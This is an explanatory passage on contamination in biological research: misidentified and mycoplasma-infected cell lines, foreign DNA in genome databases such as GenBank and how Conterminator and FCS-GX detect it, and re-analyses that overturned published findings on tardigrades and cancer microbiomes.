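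Of the papers that Horbach and Halffman found, 57% dated from 2000 or later, and the number per year was still growing. But biologists were also publishing more papers overall, and the papers they found made up less than 0.8% of the literature on cells. In *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019) looked at what share of the cell lines named in papers were problematic. That share rose from 1997 to 2012 and then fell until 2018, but neither trend was strong.

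Researchers kept using cell lines after they were shown to be misidentified. The makers of ALVA-31 announced it in 1993 as a prostate cancer line, and in 2001 other researchers found it was identical to PC-3, an existing prostate cancer line. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers on ALVA-31. Twenty had used the line, the latest in 2016, and only two of the 22 mentioned the mix-up.

This can mislead researchers even though both lines are prostate cancer. One team that had seen an effect in ALVA-31 repeated the experiment in PC-3 to make sure it was not peculiar to one type of cell. They were testing the same cells twice, so the second result added no independent support. Another misidentified line, JCA-1, was supposed to be prostate cancer but came from a bladder tumour. Of the 18 papers published after its exposure, 14 used it with no sign that the researchers knew.

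### What a citation shows

Horbach and Halffman estimate that the contaminated papers had received over 500,000 citations, excluding self-citations. Their abstract describes this as half a million citing papers, but the number of citing papers could be lower because one paper can cite several contaminated ones.

Many of the citing papers may be sound. The error spreads only if the original finding depends on the cells' identity and the citing paper depends on that finding. Some experiments need only a human cell that grows well, and they may give the same result in HeLa as in the cells named on the label. Researchers also cite papers for background or to disagree with them. Of the 15 most recent papers that cited the paper that introduced a group of misidentified thymus lines, two cited it only because they used its method for making cell lines.

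Horbach and Halffman did not check how many of the citing papers relied on a false result, which would require reading each one. Their total therefore measures how widely the contaminated papers were cited, and the number of wrong conclusions remains unknown. They suggest that journals attach a short notice to each affected paper stating what the cells really were. Readers could then judge the results, and data that are valid for the true cells would stay in use. Horbach and Halffman would reserve retraction for badly false conclusions that could have a major effect on later research.

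### Frozen vials and stored data

A laboratory that keeps its old cells can test them later. *Innovative use of forensic STRs for authentication of human cell lines* (2025) describes a laboratory that revived 91 samples from a collection it had begun in 1990. Eight did not match their labels. For example, a vial marked PC-3 contained LNCaP, a different prostate cancer line. Two of these mismatches were less serious because the closest matches were near relatives of the line on the label. Five other lines used in the laboratory's published work were missing from the freezer, so it could no longer check them.

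Raw data from an experiment can be better evidence than the cells, because they record what was in the culture at the time. Olarerin-George and Hogenesch (2015), in *Assessing the prevalence of mycoplasma contamination in cell culture*, used raw data to look for mycoplasma. These bacteria have no cell wall, so penicillin does not harm them. A heavily infected culture can still look clear, and the bacteria can change the activity of hundreds of genes in the cells they live on.

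RNA sequencing reads the RNA molecules in a sample to show which genes are active. It also picks up RNA from any bacteria present. Most journals require authors to deposit the raw reads in a public archive. In 2013 Olarerin-George and Hogenesch took the first million reads from each of 9,395 primate and rodent samples from 884 studies. They compared these reads with four mycoplasma genomes, then compared every match with a general database of DNA from all kinds of organisms. They discarded about 63% of the distinct matching sequences because those sequences fitted some other source at least as well.

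Tissue that has never been in culture should be free of mycoplasma, so the researchers used it as a negative control. They counted a study as contaminated if at least one sample had 100 or more mycoplasma reads per million. By that measure, 52 of the 484 studies with cultured cells (11%) were contaminated, and none of the 344 studies with uncultured samples were. The false positive rate is therefore very likely below 0.9%, which would account for at most about four of the 52.

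The true rate was probably higher, because a preparation step that should remove most bacterial RNA could have hidden infections where it worked well. Laboratories had used this step in 37% of the contaminated studies, where it evidently worked badly.

Of the 20 most contaminated studies, 18 had led to publications, the oldest from 2009, and two of these had more than 500 citations each. Olarerin-George and Hogenesch do not conclude that the findings are wrong, since some effects may be strong enough to appear in infected cells too. They also looked for effects on the host cells in one set of seven infected lymphoma cells, and found 61 genes whose activity varied with the amount of mycoplasma RNA. Shuffling the data still produced 19 such genes on average, so about a third of the links could be due to chance.

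The laboratories had collected these data for other purposes, but they deposited everything they sequenced, including reads their own studies didn't need. This made it possible to search the data for mycoplasma without the original cells or the laboratories' cooperation.

### The register and Cellosaurus

The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a volunteer group founded in 2012, maintains the *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines*. Version 14, released in February 2026, lists 608 lines. No authentic stock is known for 560 of them, so any vial with one of those names is suspect. Authentic stock exists for the other 48. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries.

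According to ICLAC's *Did you notice the name change*, committee members review test results together with information about where the tested sample came from, and they wait for more data if the case is weak. Weiskirchen (2026), in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*, points out that the evidence is still much stronger for some entries than for others.

The register also has a tab for withdrawn entries. ICLAC added it to remove B2-17, which turned out to be a legitimate descendant of the line U-251 MG (*Version 10 Release Notes*, 2020). A DNA match looks the same whether someone derived one line from another on purpose or mixed them up by accident, so a case like this depends on the records. The register can also name the wrong contaminant. The entry for COLO 720E used to give COLO 704, which is now on the register too, and has been changed to "COLO 684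 or COLO 685" (*Register of Misidentified Cell Lines Version 14 Release Notes*, 2026).

The register can include only lines that someone has tested and reported. Cellosaurus, a Swiss database that aims to describe every cell line used in research, covered 168,970 lines in June 2026, about 280 for every line on the register. It had STR profiles for only 10,073 of them (Cellosaurus, 2026). Most lines therefore have no public profile to compare with, so the register's small size is not evidence that false lines are rare.

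The result of an old test can change as the database grows. When the *International Journal of Cancer* first checked SPC-A1, supposedly a lung cancer line, the line's profile matched nothing on record. Souren and colleagues report that the editors searched again two years later and found a match to a liver cancer line. They didn't need the cells for the second search because they had kept the profile.

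### Persistent identifiers

Some cell line names are ambiguous even when the label is right. For example, C32 is the name of both a colon cancer line and a melanoma line, according to Cellosaurus' *FAQ*. Cellosaurus therefore assigns each line a permanent number, which authors can cite as a Research Resource Identifier (RRID). According to *A decade of GigaScience*, 25 journals began asking authors for RRIDs in February 2014. The RRID website added cell lines in 2016. Authors have to look up a line to get its number, and the page displays a warning if the line is misidentified.

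Babic and colleagues tested whether authors who cite cell lines by Research Resource Identifier (RRID) are less likely to use problematic lines. They used software to find cell line names in the methods sections of about two million papers and compared the names with a list of problematic lines. Of 305,161 names, 8.7% were on the list, or 5.1% if the spelling had to match exactly. Of 1,502 lines cited by RRID, 3.3% were on the list.

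Some authors may have dropped a cell line after seeing the warning. Careful authors may also be more likely to use RRIDs. Babic and colleagues checked the journals that published the RRID papers and found that 17.1% of their papers with cell lines named a problematic one, compared with 16.1% overall, so these journals did not have an unusually low rate. This check does not rule out differences between individual authors.

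The comparison also covers only names. A researcher may use a listed line properly, knowing what it really is. A correct RRID on an unlisted line identifies the cells the researcher meant to use, but cannot confirm what was in the vial.

### Journal rules

After a 2007 call to make cell line authentication a condition of grants and publication, the editors of the *International Journal of Cancer* asked other leading journals and funders to join them in requiring it. The others declined, saying that authors and reviewers were responsible for avoiding false lines. Rood's *Know Thy Cells* reported that *Nature* and its associated journals later began asking authors to check their lines against a public list of known false ones. This check cannot detect false lines that are not yet on the list.

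Many papers that use cell lines still don't report testing them. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* ranked journals by the share of their 2019 cell-line papers that mentioned a check for identity or contamination. The share was 71% at *eLife*, which ranked first, and 52% at the journal in fourth place.

Proof of identity can also be false. The *International Journal of Cancer* accepts a recent invoice instead of a test if the supplier guarantees its lines. Souren and colleagues found that several Chinese suppliers were selling HeLa-contaminated cells under other names, sometimes with misleading test reports. The journal had to start correcting papers it had already published. It also received six other manuscripts with clearly falsified documents.

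Paper mills, which produce fake manuscripts, copy genuine test reports. The journal therefore advises authors not to publish the detailed traces from their DNA tests. This makes forgery harder, but it also leaves later auditors without evidence they could have used to recheck a cell line's identity.

Souren and colleagues followed up 63 manuscripts with serious cell line problems that the *International Journal of Cancer* had not accepted. The editors had explained the problems to the authors. Fifty of the manuscripts later appeared in other journals, 45 of them with the data from the misidentified lines still included. For 32 of these, the authors could not have switched to the right cells, because no authentic stock is known. In five cases, data from a known false line appeared under the name of a different line.

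## Searching all of GenBank for sequences from the wrong organism

Auditing a genome database is in one way easier than auditing cell lines. Every entry is a string of letters that anyone can download, so nobody has to ask laboratories for frozen vials. If bacterial DNA is in an entry labeled "turkey", it should match bacterial entries elsewhere in the same database. For years the obstacle was the amount of computing needed to compare every entry with every other.

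### How foreign DNA got past the early screens

A sequencing machine reads whatever DNA is in the sample. Reads from foreign DNA overlap one another but seldom overlap the host's, so assembly software usually puts them in separate, short contigs. Sometimes the software wrongly joins foreign and host DNA in one contig. It can also put a foreign contig into a scaffold, a chain of contigs in their estimated order with runs of the letter N marking the gaps. A short bacterial contig in the middle of an animal scaffold then looks like part of an animal chromosome.

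NCBI has long screened the assemblies it receives. According to Steinegger and Salzberg, a program called VecScreen looks for synthetic DNA that laboratories use. A second search uses BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, to compare the assembly with common contaminants. Astashyn and colleagues report that in 2022 NCBI found contamination in one in ten new genomes from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and in more than one in three from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). But the searches relied on very close matches to a limited list of contaminants, so they could miss an obscure soil bacterium or a parasite that nobody had sequenced.

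Comparing every sequence with every other was the obvious way to find contamination, but Steinegger and Salzberg estimated that BLAST would need about 30,000 CPU-years to do this for RefSeq alone, or more than 900 years on a 32-core computer. The number of pairs grows with the square of the database's size, so doubling the database quadruples the work, and GenBank was doubling about every 18 months.

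### Conterminator step by step

Steinegger and Salzberg's program, Conterminator, avoids most of these comparisons. It cuts every sequence into segments of 1,000 bases and takes up to 100 "words" of 24 letters from each. A fixed formula picks the words, so two segments with the same stretch of DNA tend to yield the same words. The program then sorts all the words, which brings together the segments that share one.

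Conterminator compares each segment in a group only with the group's longest sequence. A group of 1,000 needs 999 comparisons, instead of the 499,500 needed to compare all pairs, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the database. The program keeps a match if it covers at least 100 bases and at least 90% of the letters agree.

Next the program checks whether the matching sequences come from different kingdoms. It uses five: bacteria and archaea together, fungi, animals, plants, and all other eukaryotes. DNA from different kingdoms should almost never be this similar, so a match between a bird and a bacterium is suspicious. The first search used only a sample of words, so it may have missed some copies of the suspicious stretches. The program therefore searches again, more thoroughly, comparing all the segments with only the suspicious stretches.

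A match does not show which of the two entries is wrong, so Steinegger and Salzberg used contig length to decide. If the matching DNA lies on a contig shorter than 20,000 bases in one kingdom and on a longer contig in another, Conterminator labels the shorter one as the contaminant. For example, a 3,000-base contig in a turkey genome that matches a complete bacterial chromosome is probably bacterial. For contigs inside scaffolds, the program finds each contig's ends by looking for the nearest Ns.

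The rule misses foreign contigs longer than 20,000 bases. The standard settings also ignore contamination within a kingdom, such as human DNA in a mouse genome. Steinegger and Salzberg left out viruses because some viruses insert their DNA into their hosts' genomes.

Conterminator processed RefSeq in 5 days and GenBank in 12 days on a single 32-core machine. It flagged 2,161,746 sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). The paper's abstract swaps the two counts. Over 95% of the contamination in GenBank was in eukaryotic genomes, which tend to be assembled in more pieces because they are larger and more repetitive.

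Annotation software predicts which stretches of DNA encode proteins, and in some of the flagged contigs it had predicted proteins that do not exist. About a fifth of the flagged RefSeq contigs carried such predictions, 47,943 proteins in all. The largest group of near-identical proteins contained 185, labeled as coming from widely separated branches of the bacteria, and 166 of them were exactly the same. Their contigs match a stretch of sheep DNA, but a biologist might take the proteins for a single essential one that evolution had preserved for an immense time.

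Steinegger and Salzberg also ran a separate search on proteins, which does not depend on contig length. It groups proteins that are at least 95% identical and, where a group spans several kingdoms, flags the kingdom with the fewest members. This search found a contig of 1.66 million bases in the genome of the golden silk orb-weaver spider that matches a bacterial genome over nearly 90% of its length but is far too long for the 20,000-base rule to flag. However, human DNA has contaminated many bacterial genomes, and in groups containing that DNA, the majority vote would wrongly flag the human entry.

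### Bacterial DNA in the worm and human genomes

To look for false alarms, Steinegger and Salzberg checked the results for 928 curated microbial genomes and the genomes of seven well-studied species, including humans, mice and yeast. Conterminator had flagged nothing in any of them. When they dropped the 20,000-base limit for these genomes, Conterminator found two matches.

One was in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny, intensively studied worm. A stretch of 4,231 bases in its X chromosome matched the gut bacterium *E. coli* perfectly. This could have been a mistake by the program, or bacterial DNA could really have become part of the worm's genome. To check, Steinegger and Salzberg took the raw reads from a more recent sequencing of the same strain and aligned them to the chromosome. Elsewhere on the chromosome, the reads covered each base about 99.8 times on average. At that depth, with reads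 of 30 bases, about 14,000 reads should have aligned to the suspect stretch, but only six did. A newer assembly of the worm's genome also lacks the stretch, so the reference is almost certainly wrong, though the reads don't show how the bacterial DNA got in.

The other match was in the human reference genome, in an alternative version of part of chromosome 10. Its first 170,000 bases or so match the main version of the chromosome perfectly. The last 18,000 match only *Acidithiobacillus thiooxidans*, a bacterium. Steinegger and Salzberg do not report checking this match against raw reads, but the abrupt switch from a perfect human match to a bacterial one is hard to explain except as contamination.

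Raw reads are a good check on an assembly because they are closer to the original sample, but they can be contaminated too. *Unveiling Novel Viral Diversity, Biogeography, and Host Networks in Wildlife* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) screened 57,536 public sets of reads from wild mammals and birds. A first pass found 887 with a lot of mitochondrial DNA from a species other than the recorded one. A closer comparison confirmed contamination in 169 of these, and in 107 of the 169 the foreign DNA was human.

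### FCS-GX and more tolerant matching

Conterminator detects only near-identical DNA, so the database must contain a close relative of the contaminant. NCBI designed FCS-GX (Astashyn et al.) to recognise more distant relatives too.

FCS-GX also looks for shared words, but it simplifies them first. It takes 56 bases, discards every third one, and records each remaining base only as "A or G" or "C or T". Cells read genes three bases at a time, and the third base can often change without altering the protein. Mutations also swap A with G, or C with T, more often than they make other changes. The simplified words therefore ignore many of the differences that build up between related species. For example, GCATTG and GCGCTG encode the same two amino acids but differ at the third and fourth bases. An ordinary word search would treat them as different, but FCS-GX matches them because it discards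 the third base and puts T and C in the same class.

FCS-GX extends these initial matches into longer alignments and identifies the group of organisms each sequence most resembles. It then compares that group with the species the submitter declared. This comparison shows which entry is wrong without relying on contig length. The program can also find some contamination within a kingdom because it divides animals, for example, into smaller groups such as primates.

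FCS-GX's sensitivity depends heavily on its reference collection, which held 709 billion bases from 47,754 species and other groups. When the contaminating species was in the collection, the program detected over 95% of 1,000-base fragments in 76% of the prokaryotic test genomes and 91% of the eukaryotic ones. Without that species it missed much more, especially when the DNA came from animals or plants. This is partly because the collection contains fewer of them and partly because genes, where tolerant matching works best, make up little of their DNA. The program detected longer fragments more easily, but 81% of the contaminants it found in GenBank were no longer than 1,000 bases. Because it misses more of these short fragments, its totals are probably too low.

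In April 2023 NCBI ran FCS-GX on the nearly 1.6 million genomes then in GenBank. It flagged 36.8 billion bases, or 0.16% of all the bases, in 23.4 million sequences with 2.9 million annotated proteins. Bacteria accounted for 71% of the suspect DNA. Half of the flagged bases came from only 161 genomes, most of them in very small pieces.

The contaminated share of GenBank stayed about the same from 2017 to 2023, even though sequencing technology and screening tools improved. Better technology does seem to help, since genomes assembled into long contigs, which often come from newer machines, had 87% less contamination than the rest. But 161 genomes contain half the contamination, so the overall share may depend more on how many heavily contaminated assemblies researchers submit each year than on ordinary practice.

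FCS-GX also found whole genomes labeled with the wrong species. In 1,040 entries, at least 90% of the sequence appeared to be foreign. Several of these were labeled as insect genomes, but the submitters' comments described them as genomes of *Rickettsia*, a bacterium that lives inside cells. The DNA in these entries was sound, but the species name was wrong.

### When foreign DNA really belongs there

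Some genomes contain DNA from another species because a gene has moved between species and become part of the recipient's chromosomes. This is called horizontal or lateral gene transfer, and it is common among bacteria and rarer between bacteria and animals. A program that compares sequences will report bacterial DNA in another organism's entry whether it came from gene transfer or contamination. An auditor may therefore mistakenly delete a real gene or report contamination as a discovery about evolution.

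Conterminator's length rule offers some protection, because a transferred gene normally sits inside a long contig of the host's DNA. NCBI tested FCS-GX on 3,920 bacterial and archaeal genomes with well-supported transfers. FCS-GX flagged a sequence as mixed in origin in 8 of them, or 0.2%, compared with 0.4% in GenBank at large, so known transfers did not cause extra flags. In six of the eight genomes, a flag overlapped a known transfer, but none of those flags would have led NCBI to remove the sequence.

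Insects and roundworms need more care because *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in their cells, is known to insert its DNA into their chromosomes. FCS-GX labels these cases separately. It found 1,176 possible insertions in 366 invertebrate genomes.

Nobody yet knows whether some matches are contamination. In *Improving taxonomic inference from ancient environmental metagenomes by masking microbial-like regions*, Oskolkov, Jin and colleagues (2025) cut a large collection of microbial genomes into 60-base pieces and aligned them to 4,294 plant and animal genomes. Six genomes from the horse family and one from the white rhinoceros all contained stretches resembling the same *Streptococcus* bacterium. Different sequencing centres had submitted the seven genomes, which makes a shared laboratory contaminant unlikely. Horses and rhinos are related, so the bacterium might live in both and have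 got into the samples, or their common ancestor might have passed down DNA that happens to resemble the bacterium's. Oskolkov and colleagues therefore call such stretches "microbial-like" and do not claim that all of them are contamination.

The raw reads can help here, as they did for the worm. A gene that is really part of a chromosome should have about the same read depth as the DNA around it, and some reads should cross the boundary. This check is impossible for a match in an old genome whose reads nobody deposited.

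### References that are themselves contaminated

All these programs check a sequence by comparing it with other entries, some of which are also wrong. One source of Conterminator's false alarms in the mouse genome, mentioned earlier, was a plant sequence contaminated with mouse satellite DNA, a highly repetitive kind of sequence. The mouse genome matched this contamination, but because the other entry was labeled as plant, the program reported a match between kingdoms and flagged the mouse sequence as contaminated.

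The genome of the thicket tinamou, a bird, seemed to contain whale DNA because both it and the sperm whale genome contained DNA from *Sarcocystis* or a similar parasite. FCS-GX found 129.9 million bases of parasite DNA in the tinamou genome and 24.3 million in the whale genome, including a block of 13.8 million bases at the start of the whale's chromosome 1. Anyone who trusted the whale genome would have correctly concluded that the tinamou genome was contaminated but misidentified the source.

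A gap in the reference collection can have a similar effect. Niemann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRef*, found what appeared to be African mole-rat DNA in the genome of a tapeworm from Argentina. The worm had come from an agouti, a South American rodent whose genome is not in the databases. When they searched more rodent genomes, over 99% of the suspect sequences matched a close relative of that agouti better than the mole-rat. The DNA was foreign to the tapeworm, but FCS-GX had matched it to the agouti's nearest relative in its reference collection.

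NCBI tries to keep the FCS-GX collection clean by screening each genome in it against the others. It removes the contaminants it finds, leaves out short sequences, and excludes any assembly if over 20% of it looks foreign. This process is partly circular because the program helps to clean the collection it relies on. If several references shared the same contaminant under the same wrong label, their matches to one another would seem to confirm that label.

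Physeter, the program presented in *Contamination in Reference Sequence Databases* (Lupo, Van Vlierberghe and colleagues, 2021), divides the reference collection into ten parts and estimates each genome's contamination ten times, leaving out a different part each time. If one result differs sharply from the other nine, the estimate depends on a few references, and those deserve a closer look. Physeter reports the median of the ten results, but a single bad reference is present in nine of the ten runs, so the spread of the results may be a better warning.

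### How much the methods disagree

Lupo and colleagues compared Physeter with CheckM, the most widely cited contamination test for bacterial genomes. CheckM looks for genes that should occur exactly once. If a genome has two versions of several such genes, it probably contains DNA from a second organism. Physeter instead cuts the whole genome into 250-base pieces and looks up each one in its reference collection.

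They ran CheckM on 111,088 bacterial genomes in RefSeq and judged its results doubtful for 12,326, mostly because CheckM had not placed the genome clearly in the same group as NCBI's label. They then ran Physeter on those. Counting a genome as contaminated if at least 5% of it was foreign, they got these results:

| | Physeter: contaminated | Physeter: clean |
|---|---|---|
| CheckM: contaminated | 46 | 384 |
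| CheckM: clean | 133 | 11,759 |

The two programs agreed on about 96% of the genomes, but nearly all of those were genomes that neither program flagged. Of the 563 genomes that at least one program flagged, both flagged only 46, or 8%, so researchers using different programs would have had very different lists of suspect genomes. The genomes compared were difficult for CheckM, and the two programs might agree more often on the rest of RefSeq.

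This is partly because the programs measure different things. *Contamination detection in genomic data* (Cornet and Baurain, 2022) reviewed 18 detection tools and distinguished redundant from non-redundant contamination. Redundant contamination adds a second version of something the genome already has, and counting single-copy genes is a good way to detect it. Non-redundant contamination adds DNA with no counterpart in the genome or replaces a missing piece, so CheckM finds no duplicated genes to count.

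Lupo and colleagues could not determine which program was right in the disputed cases. The raw reads might have helped, but they were not public for more than half of the disputed genomes. They advise counting only the genomes that both programs flag if the purpose is to limit false alarms, and counting those that either program flags if it is to miss fewer contaminated genomes. By the second rule, and using CheckM alone where its results seemed sound, they counted 1,395 of the RefSeq genomes (1.25%) as contaminated.

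Newer tools still give conflicting results. *Genomic representativeness and chimerism in large collections of SAGs and MAGs* (2024) used CheckM to remove the worst genomes from a collection of marine microbes. A newer program, GUNC, still flagged about 11% of the remaining genomes that researchers had pieced together from mixed seawater samples. GUNC's results also differed markedly from those of another recent program, MDMcleaner.

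Conterminator and FCS-GX agree better in some tests than in others. FCS-GX confirmed 88% of the sequences that Conterminator had flagged in a large set of GenBank and RefSeq assemblies, and more than doubled the number of suspect sequences. Niemann and colleagues ran both tools on 831 genomes, mostly of parasites and fungi. FCS-GX flagged 347 million bases in 430 genomes, and Conterminator flagged 365 million in 801. Together they flagged 528 million, so both must have flagged about 184 million of the same bases, roughly a third of the total. Niemann and colleagues had altered Conterminator to catch longer stretches and DNA from animal hosts, so this did not test its usual settings. They suspect that Conterminator flagged more genomes partly because it counts any close match between kingdoms, which would include real gene transfers.

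### Cleaning RefSeq while GenBank stays an archive

NCBI can choose what goes into RefSeq, so it began its cleanup there. Its staff reviewed the FCS-GX results by hand, then replaced some contaminated assemblies with better ones, dropped some, and asked submitters to approve corrected versions of others. They cleaned 124 eukaryotic genomes, removing 548 million bases and 34,337 supposed genes. They also removed 1,284 prokaryotic genomes, in addition to 5,694 that an earlier check had found. Contamination fell from its 2020 peaks by 90% in RefSeq's eukaryotic genomes and by 53% in its prokaryotic ones. About 265 million suspect bases remained, or 0.01% of the collection.

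GenBank is harder to clean, because changes there need the submitter's consent. NCBI's *NLM GenBank and SRA Data Processing* says that staff must verify that a request to remove data is valid, for instance by checking that it came from the submitter. This can work well when submitters cooperate. The turkey genome was the most contaminated in RefSeq on Conterminator's first scan, with 6,698 foreign fragments averaging about 400 bases. After Steinegger and Salzberg wrote to them, the researchers who had assembled the genome removed all the fragments and another 39,413 very short contigs. But some submitters have presumably retired or moved on, and an outsider who finds an error cannot correct it.

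NCBI can still attach a warning to a genome. By early 2024 it had cleaned 100 GenBank genomes and marked as "contaminated" 409 others that each had more than 10 million suspect bases. It has also screened new submissions with FCS-GX since May 2023.

GenBank exchanges data with archives in Europe and Japan, and their joint body, INSDC, has a common policy on replaced records. When a submitter replaces a record, the archives remove the old one from their search tools where possible but keep it available under its accession number, the permanent code that identifies it. Researchers auditing an old study can therefore still look up exactly which sequence it used. The European archive's policy, ENA's *Data Availability Policy*, also provides for removing data from search tools where possible if the owner finds contamination and cannot correct it right away. However, NCBI warns that databases outside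 its control hold a snapshot from the day they retrieved the data and may lack later corrections.

### Contamination found since 2025

Several recent studies have found contamination still in circulation. Niemann and colleagues examined 831 genomes and found that 262 had more than 100,000 foreign bases each. The entry for *Elaeophora elaphi*, a worm that infects red deer, consisted entirely of bacterial DNA. The team downloaded the genomes in January 2023, a few months before NCBI began using FCS-GX on new submissions, so some may have improved since.

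They also measured how much the contamination affects parasite detection with these genomes. They simulated the DNA in samples of ancient faeces and searched it for matches to the parasite genomes. With the original genomes, contamination caused about 38,000 false matches per sample. After they removed the suspect DNA, about 200 of them remained. Errors like these have also led to false discoveries, including reports that genes had moved between species.

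Oskolkov and colleagues found that 1.4% of the Tibetan antelope genome in RefSeq was microbial-like, the highest share among the mammals they examined. During their study, NCBI flagged the genome as contaminated and replaced it with a version in which the share was 0.12%. NCBI had reached the same judgement separately, which is good evidence that the researchers' method works.

Cleaning can remove genuine DNA too. *Contamination of fungal genomes of Onygenaceae (Phylum Ascomycota) in public databases* (Granados-Casas, Fernández-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) identified four of eleven reference genomes from one fungal family as contaminated, with 5–12% of their fragments matching bacteria. The researchers kept only the contigs that resembled high-quality genomes of related fungi. In *Amauroascus niger*, the worst case by some measures, this cut the number of predicted genes from 11,427 to 7,534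 and the total length by a third. It removed 3,151 contigs, although NCBI's screen had flagged only 1,667 sequences. The share of expected fungal genes present and complete fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%, so most of the loss was probably harmless. But a gene unique to this fungus would have no counterpart in its relatives, so this method could discard it without any sign of a problem.

New assemblies still arrive with foreign DNA in them. *A Draft Genome Assembly of Argania spinosa* (2026) describes the genome of the argan tree. NCBI's screen flagged 2,151 of the assembly's 141,708 sequences for removal, and these made up about 0.6% of its DNA. The largest group of flagged sequences came from fungi. The researchers removed the flagged sequences from the final assembly.

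Synthetic DNA has also got past the screens. Laboratories often sequence many samples at once, attaching a short synthetic tag to each sample's DNA so that software can sort the reads and then trim off the tags. In *Barbell reveals and resolves demultiplexing and trimming issues in Nanopore data*, Beeloo, Groot Koerkamp and colleagues (2026) searched NCBI's core nucleotide database for the tags used with one company's machines. They found 565 matches, 338 of them exact, in entries that ranged from viruses and bacteria to the mitochondria of a sea snail. One bacterial contig contained the same tag 11 times. VecScreen was meant to detect synthetic DNA of this general kind.

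A gene-counting test cannot detect such tags, because they contain no genes. Beeloo and colleagues assembled 64 genomes from reads trimmed with the manufacturer's software, and seven of the assemblies still contained tag sequence. CheckM2, the successor to CheckM, gave the bacterial assemblies the same average contamination, 1.00%, whether the reads were trimmed with that software or with Beeloo and colleagues' own more thorough program.

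Leftover tags in new data can also match leftover tags in the references. When Beeloo and colleagues classified their reads against a respected database of microbial genomes, 103,547 reads appeared to come from the bacterial family Balneolaceae. All of them matched a single assembly, which also contained tag sequence. After the more thorough trimming, the same reads no longer matched any family.

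## Re-analyses that overturned published discoveries

Foreign DNA in a genome database does harm only when someone mistakes it for the organism's own. In a few cases, researchers have used the original teams' public raw data to trace a published discovery back to such DNA.

### A tardigrade with too many bacterial genes

Tardigrades are animals less than a millimetre long, and many can survive drying out. In 2015 Boothby and colleagues published the first genome of the tardigrade *Hypsibius dujardini* and reported that about one-sixth of its genes had come from other species, mainly bacteria. They suggested these genes might explain how tardigrades withstand extreme conditions.

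Arakawa (2016), in *No evidence for extensive horizontal gene transfer*, points out that the team itself reported other organisms in its tardigrade cultures. The assembly was also much larger than earlier estimates of the genome, which gave further reason for doubt. Koutsovoulos, Kumar and colleagues (2016) sequenced the species independently and filtered out reads from other organisms. They found strong evidence of transfer for only 0.4% of 23,021 predicted genes and put the upper limit at 1–2%.

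Delmont and Eren (2016), in *Identifying contamination with advanced visualization and analysis practices*, traced most of the other genes to contamination. They aligned reads from 11 separately prepared batches of DNA, nine from Boothby's team and two from Koutsovoulos's, to the Boothby assembly. Real tardigrade DNA should appear consistently across the batches, and scaffolds totalling 182 million bases did. The remaining scaffolds, about 70 million bases, did not, and they held 96.1% of the supposedly transferred genes. Only 0.05% of the reads from a separate study of tardigrade RNA matched these remaining scaffolds, so the animal made little or no use of the genes on them.

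The assembly contained three nearly complete bacterial genomes. Boothby's test for foreign genes had flagged none of the 4,459 genes in one of them, so it had missed a lot of bacterial DNA and misclassified what it did find. *Comparative genomics of the tardigrades Hypsibius dujardini and Ramazzottius varieornatus* leaves open whether transferred genes help tardigrades survive drying out.

These corrections came within months, but a similar error in a mite genome spread to another study. *Discovery of a bacteriophage sequence in a mite genome assembly* (Luque-Jiménez, Moreno-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published genome of the mite *Oppiella nova* contained 41 fragments of the bacterium *Acinetobacter guillouiae*, which carried 491 supposed mite genes. In 2023 another group searching for bacteria that shared a gene linked to antibiotic resistance found the gene listed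 under *Oppiella* and mistook the mite for a bacterium.

### Microbial signatures for 32 cancers

A few microbes are known to cause cancer, such as the papillomavirus HPV in the cervix and *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. But in 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mixture of microbes, based on 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour sequencing data. Most of their classifiers were 95–100% accurate. For 20 cancer types, they reported that microbial DNA in the patient's blood was enough to identify the tumour. According to Retraction Watch, the study was key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

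TCGA had sequenced the tumours to study human DNA, but sequencing would also have picked up any microbes in the samples. Poore and colleagues therefore took the reads that TCGA's software had failed to match to the human genome. They compared these reads with 59,974 microbial genomes using Kraken, a program that looks for exact matches of at least 31 bases. This gave them read counts for 1,993 genera in every sample. They then normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories and trained a classifier to recognise each cancer type.

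The first warning was that many of the microbes were unlikely to be found in people. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, looked up the genera on which the classifiers relied most. The top genus for bladder cancer was *Leucothrix*, which lives on seaweed. For prostate cancer it was *Ignicoccus*, known from hydrothermal vents, and for cervical cancer it was a group of viruses that infects grapevines. These matches did not prove a serious error, since software can mistake a real human microbe for a relative that lives elsewhere, so the sequencing reads had to be re-examined.

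### Human reads counted as bacteria

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues compared the supposedly non-human reads from 1,255 samples of three cancer types with a newer, complete human genome. They found that an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million of these reads per sample were human, depending on the cancer.

Leftover human reads mattered because they could match sequences in the microbial database. Thousands of draft bacterial genomes in the public archives contain human DNA labeled as bacterial, and Poore and colleagues had used many draft genomes. They had also left the human genome out of their database, so a human read could match a mislabeled bacterial entry but not its true source.

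To test this explanation, Gihawi and colleagues examined one bladder tumour, sample s2707, in detail. The original study had counted 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads in it. They found one such read when they used a database of complete microbial genomes that also included the human genome.

Gihawi and colleagues then tried to recreate the error. Poore and colleagues had downloaded their bacterial genomes in June 2016, so Gihawi and colleagues built a database of the 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, in GenBank as of that year. They searched it with the roughly 12 million reads from s2707 that had not matched the older human reference. In that search, 1,434,287 read pairs matched *Streptococcus*. When they compared the matching reads with the complete human genome, 98.1% were human. They then added the human genome to the database and repeated the search, which cut the count to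 10,792. They ran the same test on *Waddlia*, another genus that the original study had found in abundance.

| Database | *Streptococcus* | *Waddlia* |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 327,985 | 20,673 |
| Complete microbial genomes, plus human | 1 | 0 |
| Genomes of that genus only, drafts included | 1,434,287 | 197,811 |
| Genomes of that genus, plus human | 10,792 | 174 |

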